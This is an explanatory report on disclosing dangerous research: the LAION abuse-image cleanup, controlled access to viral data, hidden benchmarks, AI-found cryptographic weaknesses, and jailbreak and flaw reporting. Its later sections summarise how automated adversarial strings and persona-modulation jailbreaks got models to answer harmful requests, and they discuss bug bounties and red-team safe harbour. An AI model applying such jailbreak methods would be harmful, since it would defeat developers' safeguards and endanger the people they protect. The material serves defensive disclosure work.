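5. It used a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn to look for images that no database yet contained, and sent the likeliest to the Canadian centre.
6. It compared the exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

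The researchers viewed no abuse images themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media reported that they found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. About 30% of the links they checked were already dead, so models trained earlier could have learned from images that nobody can now examine. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

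LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, as the report came out, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg journalists only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair by the standards of coordinated disclosure. LAION needed no patch and could have taken down its own copy as soon as it heard, but earlier notice would not have removed the many copies on other people's computers.

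Cleaning LAION's dataset was difficult because a public record of the deleted entries would have been a directory of abuse images. Thiel had seen no safe way to publish such a correction and thought the dataset needed a much larger change. LAION hid the illegal links among many harmless ones. It compared the dataset's stored fingerprints and links with 16.2 million from child protection organisations, plus a further list from Thiel, and found 2,236 matches without opening any link. It then removed about 65 million more entries that had high scores for explicit content and suspicious words in their captions. Only about one in every 29,000 deletions was a matched link, so people who still had the old dataset could compare it with the new version and delete the same entries without learning which were illegal.

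LAION released the result, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. It has about 5.5 billion entries and comes in two versions. The stricter one also leaves out most other sexual material. To access either version, users have to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the illegal links and thinks over half were probably dead. The number is an upper bound only for images that the organisations already knew about. LAION matched exact fingerprints, which miss any image that has been changed even slightly, so its result doesn't rule out Thiel's higher guess.

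Withdrawing and cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on the images. Thiel thought that most of the harm came from those models and wanted websites to stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on it. Thiel did not blame openness, since the team could investigate LAION-5B only because it was public. Outsiders could not run the same check on the training data of most closed models.

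### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras, took the datasets down in April 2019 after critics objected to how they had been collected and used. Unlike LAION, they neither explained the withdrawals nor offered replacements. Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. In papers published in 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including derived versions. If the rest of the papers were similar, there were about 270 and 365 uses that year, respectively. The true figures are probably higher because the search missed some derived datasets.

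The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available through file-sharing and archive sites. No original copy of DukeMTMC turned up, but two derived datasets still contained its images. Researchers mostly used derived versions anyway, and may not have known that anything was wrong. One dataset's web page had been replaced with filler text, and the other's returned an error. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". The licence, which forbade redistributing the photographs, disappeared with the site.

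*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The two teams searched differently, which may account for some of the drop.

It would be better to withdraw a dataset by leaving a permanent page that explains what was wrong and asks people to stop using the data. Conferences could then refuse papers that relied on it. Later researchers may still need the data to study the systems built on it, so a copy could be kept for them in a secure environment instead of being deleted completely.

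### Graded access to data on viruses

Biologists have begun to apply these tools to data that could teach a model something dangerous. Evo 2 is an open model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They then checked that the omission had worked. The model predicted the DNA of such viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses function. They published the weights, the code and the rest of the training data.

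The missing sequences are available elsewhere, though. Bloomfield and colleagues report that some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, which made it better at predicting other human viruses and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise found that filtering makes protein models less capable with viruses but is not a robust safeguard by itself.

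Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data before any developer gets it. They propose five biosecurity data levels, which are unrelated to the similarly named laboratory safety levels.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, activity logs, limits on download speed |
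| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Identity checks, hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, secure research environment |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural ones | Advance screening, secure research environment |

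More than 100 researchers have endorsed treating certain biological data somewhat like health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. Euronews reported in February 2026 that no universal framework yet governed this kind of biological data and that developers were excluding it voluntarily.

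Virologists have reason to worry that access controls could delay their work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic commentary, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020 and that vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal might have placed studies of how the virus binds to human cells in level 3 or 4. It would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide whether to lift them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exception would avoid the wait, but it would also open the data when the data might be most dangerous.

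Data on viruses is already scarce. *AI-powered analysis of viral metagenomic sequencing data for rapid outbreak investigation* notes that virus datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train leading models in other fields. Existing access committees also give cause for concern. Those that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals that are difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and a new expert board to write the rules.

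A broad rule could also burden low-risk work. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model for studying viruses, kept viral data in the training set and judged the danger low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses infect humans.

The levels assume that a virus's genetic sequence alone is a poor guide to traits such as transmissibility, so they put the strictest controls on laboratory measurements of what the virus does. This assumption may prove wrong, since some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models learn to do this well, the lightly controlled data in level 1 could be enough to predict such traits, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the scheme.

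### Why benchmark makers hide questions

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for measuring what a model can do. Once its makers publish the questions and answers, both can end up in the training data of later models, which may then repeat answers from memory. Suppose a model could work out 60 of 100 answers, and had memorised a random 30 of them from its training data. It would get those 30 right and 60% of the other 70, for a score of 72. Many benchmark makers therefore withhold some or all of their questions. A model that scores 72 on the public questions and 60 on equally hard hidden ones has probably memorised some answers.

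If the test material is already public, a benchmark's makers can instead restrict which models they rank. *ViroGym* (2026), a benchmark on viral proteins, excludes a model from its main pandemic-prediction ranking if the model's training data could overlap with the test period. This works only when model developers document their training data.

Questions about weapons also need protection because a good question and its correct answer can give away part of the instructions for making one. One solution, used by WMDP-Bio, is to ask about harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. These questions can be public, but the scores measure danger only indirectly. A more direct test would ask about the dangerous knowledge itself and would have to stay private.

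Keeping a test private makes its results harder to trust. O'Brien and colleagues had the WMDP-Bio questions, so they could discover that the test rewards guessing the longest answer. In a private test, that defect or a wrong answer in the key could go unnoticed for years. Outsiders can't repeat the test on a new model without the owner's help, and testing a hosted model means sending the questions to its developer. A second laboratory with access to the questions could check the results. The owner could also publish a hash of the test, as Anthropic does for unpublished software flaws, to prove later that the questions hadn't changed.

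### Training-data summaries required by law

Two laws, including the EU's AI Act, now require developers to describe their training data even if they never share it. The AI Act requires a summary of the data. In the official template, published in July 2025, providers give the types and approximate amount of data, name the main public datasets, and state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. They must also list the web domains from which they took the most material, normally the top 10% by volume, and describe how they dealt with copyright objections and illegal content.

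California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must post a summary of their training data on their websites, covering its sources, its approximate size, when they collected it, how they cleaned it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. A datasheet covers much the same topics, including collection and processing, which voluntary documentation often leaves out.

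It is too early to fully judge compliance in the EU. Regulators could not enforce the duty until August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In California, xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. Other developers can comply without revealing much, because the law requires only a "high-level summary" and sets no penalty of its own.

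Outsiders can't check either kind of summary against the data. The summaries are also better suited to questions of copyright and privacy than to judging danger. A developer could accurately report using "scientific publications" without saying whether they included virology. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that closed datasets leave outsiders unsure what a biological model can do.

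## Publishing research with possible harmful uses

A paper can help attackers even if its authors release no model or data. It may explain a method, or just show that an attack is possible and so worth attempting. Authors who worry about this have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, which they often combine.

| Choice | What the authors do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
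| Delay | Wait for a set time or until a defence exists | Someone else may find the same thing first |
| Omitted detail | Report the result without the code, prompts or key steps | Other researchers can't fully check it, and skilled readers may fill the gap |
| Prior notice | Tell the people who can fix the problem first | Sometimes nobody can fix it |
| Review before submission | Ask colleagues or outside experts to assess the possible harm | Reviewers may share the authors' interest in publishing |
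| Restricted release | Give the sensitive parts to approved readers | Someone has to check applicants for years |

Omitting details protects people only while those details are hard to work out. Coinlive reports a claim by Sreeram Kannan, founder of the company EigenCloud, that two students with AI agents got about 80% of the way to an unpublished Google result in a weekend. The result concerns quantum attacks against the type of signature that Bitcoin uses. Kannan was also promoting a public contest on the same problem, so the figure deserves some caution. But agents do make it easier to look for a missing step once people know it exists.

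### From open by default to ethics checks

Biologists and computer security researchers were assessing the risks of publication long before most AI researchers considered doing so. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether some AI work, such as research on attacking computer systems, should be assessed similarly, or whether that would be premature. It suggested that trusted organisations could share some offensive security research among themselves. It also observed that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property.

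Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found a conflict between two principles of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One calls for restricting publication when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety, while the other calls for AI research to stay open to everyone. The declaration doesn't explain how to choose between them. The condition for restriction is also hard to meet, since a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening would not count as very likely.

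People who disagree about publication may also value different things about openness. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) attributes the field's strong norm of sharing to two aims, spreading the benefits of research and letting researchers criticise and extend each other's work. Some precautions interfere with only one of these aims. For example, a voice cloning paper that omits the trained model still lets other researchers criticise the method but gives the public nothing to use.

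Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. The Partnership, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to make discussion of its consequences normal. It asked research leaders to consider those consequences early in a project and to commend staff who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to create a separate process for risky papers. Considering consequences early is probably the most useful recommendation, because a student who has spent a year on a project has a strong reason to publish it.

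In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The programme chairs reported that about 9% of submissions had no such section. Of more than 9,000 submissions, they sent 13 to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of the statements. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but while some described specific consequences, others were very general. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that researchers needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what makes a good statement. Neither study could show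 whether writing a statement had led anyone to change a project or withhold a result.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Under its 2025 rules, the organisers reject any paper without the checklist. Authors must state on the checklist whether they have discussed the work's possible harms and, if they are releasing a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse, what safeguards they have put in place. They may answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explain why. Technical reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the people making the final decision. ICML, another large conference, has required impact statements since 2024, but supplies a stock sentence for authors who see nothing worth highlighting.

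These checks also come late, because authors can post a paper online before a conference reviews it, and a rejection doesn't remove it from the internet. Ethics review therefore can't keep a dangerous method secret, but it can improve how researchers describe a risk and discourage some bad projects.

### Fixing DNA screening before publishing the flaw

A Microsoft-led research team dealt with the danger much earlier. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for the genes of dangerous proteins by comparing it with known threats. AI design tools can rewrite such a protein so that it looks unfamiliar but might still work, and the team wanted to know whether the software would detect it.

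In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested screening systems entirely on computers. According to heise online's *Study*, they used an open-source AI tool to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, and thousands got through. Jacob Beal, whose team makes one of the systems, tried 10,000 variants of a single toxin and told The Tech (2025) that they passed easily.

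The researchers told the people who could repair the software before they told the public. They borrowed the procedure from computer security and kept the work confidential while they tested possible fixes with screening providers and synthesis companies. *The Paraphrase Project*, the team's account of the work, reports that four synthesis companies took part. The fix then spread as a software update, so companies that used an improved system didn't need to develop their own fix.

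*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that, after the update, the systems caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function. This is a share of sequences, so it is weak evidence of how many attackers the software would stop. As GlobalSpec notes, the variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how the proteins would actually behave. Some of the 3% that the systems missed may be harmless.

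The update also can't help where nobody screens orders, and a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine doesn't have to order from a company. James Diggans, one of the study's co-authors, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 US executive order encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers for this reason. President Trump has since revoked the executive order. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also raised the problem of recognising dangerous proteins that don't resemble any known threat.

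The journal *Science* published the paper without the most sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Switzerland, controls access to the rest. It sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access have to explain who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and experts review the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement also provides for loosening the restrictions later and for transferring control to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

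This is better than the usual offer to share data "on request", because the authors don't have to judge strangers themselves or keep answering emails for decades. It also lets other specialists test the 97% figure. IBBIS isn't completely independent of the work, though, since its employee Tessa Alexanian is a co-author. A scientist whom IBBIS turns down might reasonably want to appeal to someone else.

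### Publishing attacks on weak encryption

Google DeepMind could be more open about the weaknesses its AI agents found in RSA encryption because the weaknesses affected keys that people should already have replaced. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. An older 1,024-bit key is a number with just over 300 digits, while modern keys have at least 2,048 bits, or more than 600 digits.

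DeepMind announced two findings on 6 November 2026, according to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026). Its researchers and specialists from the University of California San Diego and the French research institute Inria had guided the agents. The first concerned digital signatures, which prove, for example, that a software update comes from its stated source. Many systems add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it. The team found that padding no longer makes forgery harder if an attacker can choose about half or more of the block that the system signs.

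The agents tested an attack in a closed simulation, with a test key from an academic experiment published that September. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that forging one signature took the equivalent of 391 years on a single processor core, down from 1,380. The team finished in 3.2 days by spreading the work over as many as 300,000 cores. Most of the improvement came from better code and organisation. A real attacker would first have to get the signing system to answer about four billion requests.

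DeepMind's larger figures are estimates. The team calculated that another method would make forgery about 1,600 times more efficient when the attacker controls only a short part of the block, but hasn't run it at a realistic size. The second finding, which nobody has implemented yet, would reduce the work of breaking each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30, once an attacker had done a large calculation that all the keys share.

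DeepMind published both methods in technical papers so that other cryptographers could check them. Longer keys were already available as a remedy. The US standards agency NIST has long ruled out making new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The September experiment had already shown attackers that forgery was possible, although *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (TechSpot, 2026) noted that it also reduced the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. Publication most exposes people with old equipment that they can't easily upgrade.

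Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case with even less risk to users. In about 60 hours, Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard but that no production system was using. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry. In July it published the attack with working code and simultaneously notified NIST's public mailing list. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

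Checking such findings can take longer than making them. Mythos took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. An AI company could do damage by wrongly announcing that a cipher was broken, so part of any delay may be ordinary caution about mistakes.

### When the weak encryption is still in use

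In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model broke encryption that people relied on, and by December it had to decide. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, saying that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

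Rumours reached the public before the research was published. In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the two companies almost certainly had important results in code-breaking, and *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how this grew into a story that AI could factor large numbers easily. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that by 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Anthropic released four papers that day on a different kind of cryptography. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that they posed no immediate threat.

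The official warnings on 2 December added to the confusion. The NSA called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but it and two other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares the two statements. Both could be true if the attacks are serious but hard to carry out. A bank or hospital reading both would have struggled to tell how quickly it needed to act.

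There is a good case for keeping the methods secret. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so a 90-day deadline would give attackers the details long before most users had moved. The companies also advised defenders to adopt NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

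The silence about which algorithms are weak is harder to defend. Anthropic, OpenAI and the government can replace their most vulnerable systems first, but everyone else has to guess which ones those are. Naming the algorithms would help attackers decide where to look, though they already know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and according to the statement, laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. Secrecy may therefore not last long enough for everyone to replace the weak algorithms.

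The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. A group of independent experts could advise on the next case. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that 21 cryptographers have formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on disclosure and on responses to broken encryption. The group hasn't explained how it will choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it has any formal authority.

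### Jailbreak papers

Researchers who find jailbreaks can usually warn a company, but they differ on how much to publish afterwards. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a way to automatically generate strings of text that made models answer harmful requests. The researchers developed the strings on open models and found that many also worked on closed ones. They told the affected companies before publication, then released the method and code. They reasoned that the technique was simple, resembled earlier work and could have been discovered by any determined team.

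Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in publishing *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, which used one model to write prompts that got other models to adopt personas that would give harmful answers. They notified the companies, withheld the prompts and some details of the method, and invited safety researchers to contact them. Readers could learn the general idea from the paper but needed to do some work to reproduce the attack.

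Withholding prompts from a paper is an easy way to protect against people who would only paste them into a chatbot. It protects much less against skilled attackers, and it makes the reported success rates hard to check. Whether or not the prompts are published, the model's developer needs the full method, because a developer that receives only ten prompts can block those ten without fixing the underlying weakness.

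### Secrecy that protects a lead

Companies also withhold research because publishing it would help their competitors. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for leaving out the model's size, architecture, training data and methods, but didn't say which reason applied to which omission.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said the company had blocked research that would embarrass it, including a paper showing that its Gemini model compared badly with rivals. Another blocked paper concerned weaknesses in ChatGPT, and managers reportedly feared publishing it would look like retaliation. A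 person close to the company disputed this account and said DeepMind regularly publishes security flaws under a responsible disclosure policy.

DeepMind has a reasonable commercial interest in keeping some methods to itself. Google researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and competitors built products on it after Google published the design in 2017. But safety wouldn't explain most of the reported rules. Delaying publication for six months doesn't make a dangerous method safe unless defenders use the time, and hiding a poor comparison with a rival doesn't protect anyone outside the company.

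What a company withholds and whom it tells give outsiders clues to its motives. A company acting out of caution has reason to publish the parts that don't help attackers, warn the people at risk and end the delay once there is a fix. A company protecting a competitive lead tends to withhold whole topics, wait for a product launch and tell nobody who might compete with it. These signs aren't conclusive, because some research is both dangerous and commercially valuable.

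The December statement on encryption looks mostly like caution by this standard, because two rivals issued it together, informed the government and recommended a remedy. But they also wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", which nobody can check while the discovery dates are secret. A company in that position could let an outside expert read the dates and the withheld work under a confidentiality agreement, then publish whether they support the company's explanation. That would reveal very little to an attacker.

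### Alignment research that may speed up AI

Some researchers worry about publishing even work meant to make AI safer. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, but understanding a model better can also help people build a more capable one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is the usual example. Alignment researchers helped develop this method, which later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

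In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI feared that its insights could speed up the development of dangerous systems. It also wanted its researchers to be free to follow an idea without first deciding whether the result would be safe to publish.

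Keeping such research secret holds back a small field. Other researchers can't check unpublished work for mistakes or avoid duplicating it, and newcomers can't learn from it. The developers who would have to use a safety method may never hear of it. Companies also employ many people to improve their models, so they may well discover a useful trick without help from alignment researchers.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that it had only modestly accelerated AI and that later alignment work needed a basic method to build on. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, also from 2023, Christiano argued for publishing what existing models can do, even though this may attract investment, because people who underestimate AI prepare badly for it and unexpected progress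 can then arrive suddenly.

The disagreement is largely about whether publishing speeds up safety work more than it speeds up dangerous systems. Suppose that publishing a result brings a necessary safety method forward by two months and dangerous systems forward by one. Safety researchers gain a month, but they would lose one if the numbers were reversed. Nobody has good estimates of either number for a typical paper, and the people guessing usually want to publish, which may bias their guesses.

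Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) looked for a middle course in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculations a network performs internally. They concluded that no single rule would suit the whole field. They recommended publishing work widely if it has little potential to improve capabilities, and first showing the rest to a few trusted people and organisations.

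Sharing a paper only with trusted readers seems sensible for a result such as a cheaper way to train models, which could clearly speed up AI development. That risk is a poor reason to withhold a test that reveals deception, because other developers need the test to check their own models. Choosing the trusted readers is also difficult, because many alignment researchers work for the companies building the most capable systems. A paper that circulates only among them could still speed up the development of those systems, while academics and smaller developers never see the safety method.

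## Reporting flaws in AI systems

Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's AI product can tell the developer, report it to a coordinating body, add it to a public database or post it on social media. People who want the developer to fix it before the public hears about it often can't find anyone to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give an example from October 2025 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper had found a universal jailbreak and reported it to xAI's email address for problems with its models. The report included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but the only reply was an automated one.

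### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

A report of a flaw in a language model has to show how often the flaw occurs, because the model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A software bug, by contrast, usually appears every time someone repeats the steps that trigger it. In its public safety bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, argues that this threshold is far too high. An attack that works one time in ten would hijack about 100 agents if a criminal tried it on 1,000 people. The post also notes that OpenAI's detailed rules allow some exceptions for less reliable attacks with serious results.

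Someone reporting a flaw can rule out a fluke by giving the number of attempts and successes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at the hacking conference DEF CON 32, where participants had to submit statistically valid reports and an independent panel settled disputes.

One flaw can also affect models from many companies, as the attack strings of Zou and colleagues did, so each developer needs a warning.

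Fixes are often partial because a new wording may get past them. Google has said that completely preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible and that fixing them needs long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with the second claim because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a fix has worked, since a hosted model can change without a visible new version number.

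Fable 5, shut down in June 2026 because of a jailbreak, returned on 1 July with a new classifier from Anthropic. The classifier protected every user at once, with no patch to install, though it doesn't stop the technique every time. Few people who report flaws can expect a fix within three weeks, because few flaws lead a government to restrict the product.

### What companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. By August 2025, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Those that did were much more willing to accept reports of some kinds of AI flaws than others.

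| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a confident false answer) | 1 | 6 |

Companies gave several reasons for the exclusions. Some regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model, some saw no measurable effect on security, and others couldn't reproduce it reliably. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That justifies treating a jailbreak differently from a break-in to someone else's account, but not ignoring it, because the user may intend to use the answer to harm other people.

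The exclusions are also a poor match for the problems that occur in practice. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving these companies and found that most of the incidents involved unsafe content, while the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities.

A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google directed people to feedback tools inside its products. One of these, a thumbs-down button, gives no acknowledgement and no way to follow up. It lets users flag a particular answer but not explain a jailbreak that works on many questions.

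### FLARE-AI

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues set out to build one reporting form that would work for many recipients. They compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They identified five problems:

1. Researchers don't know where to report or what will happen next. Many had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations.
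2. The systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them differently. Google, for example, defines four types of prompt attack but accepts only three in its main programme.
3. The forms collect very different amounts of information, from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on that of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Most ask only for the model's name, though a developer also needs to know the version and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product.
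4. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a person who finds a flaw in several models has to fill in several forms.
5. Few systems give guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as AI-generated images of child abuse. Attaching such an image to a report could itself be a crime.

The experts disagreed about how long a form should be. People who report flaws wanted it short, while the developers who receive the reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore requires only six fields and shows others, up to about 30, when they are relevant.

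Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of assistants from three companies. The reporting form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher answers yes only to the second question, so the form treats the flaw as a vulnerability and adds questions about possible attackers. If the flaw had involved child sexual abuse material, the form would have stopped the submission and directed the researcher to the proper authorities.

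The researcher then names the affected models and describes the flaw. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce it, its severity for individuals and for society, and any plans to publish. The form links to the three companies' usage policies to help the researcher identify which rules the behaviour breaks.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients. In this case, the recipients would include the three developers, and perhaps an incident database and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. The researcher chooses among them, and the system sends the report by email or directly to the recipients' software. By default it keeps no copy, which is sensible because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The researcher can also download the file and send it privately.

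The system accepts reports of many flaws besides jailbreaks. Its sample report, for example, is based on a flaw that Carlini and colleagues published in 2024, which let outsiders recover the final layer of two OpenAI models through the company's API.

FLARE-AI can deliver a report but can't make a developer act on it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or leads to quicker fixes. It could also worsen an existing problem. Some of the experts warned that many reports of nearly the same jailbreak could swamp recipients, much as AI-found bugs swamped the maintainers of curl.

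FLARE-AI's design follows *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), an earlier paper on flaws found by people outside the developer. FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw, taken partly from that paper, is broad enough that a reporter doesn't have to show that a problem is a security vulnerability or has already hurt someone.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testers looking for a jailbreak usually have to ask a model for something its developer forbids. The developer can close their accounts for this, and might sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

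Two American laws create most of the risk of a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical protections on copyrighted works. It is uncertain how either law applies to an attack made of ordinary text, and that alone can deter a researcher who can't afford a lawyer.

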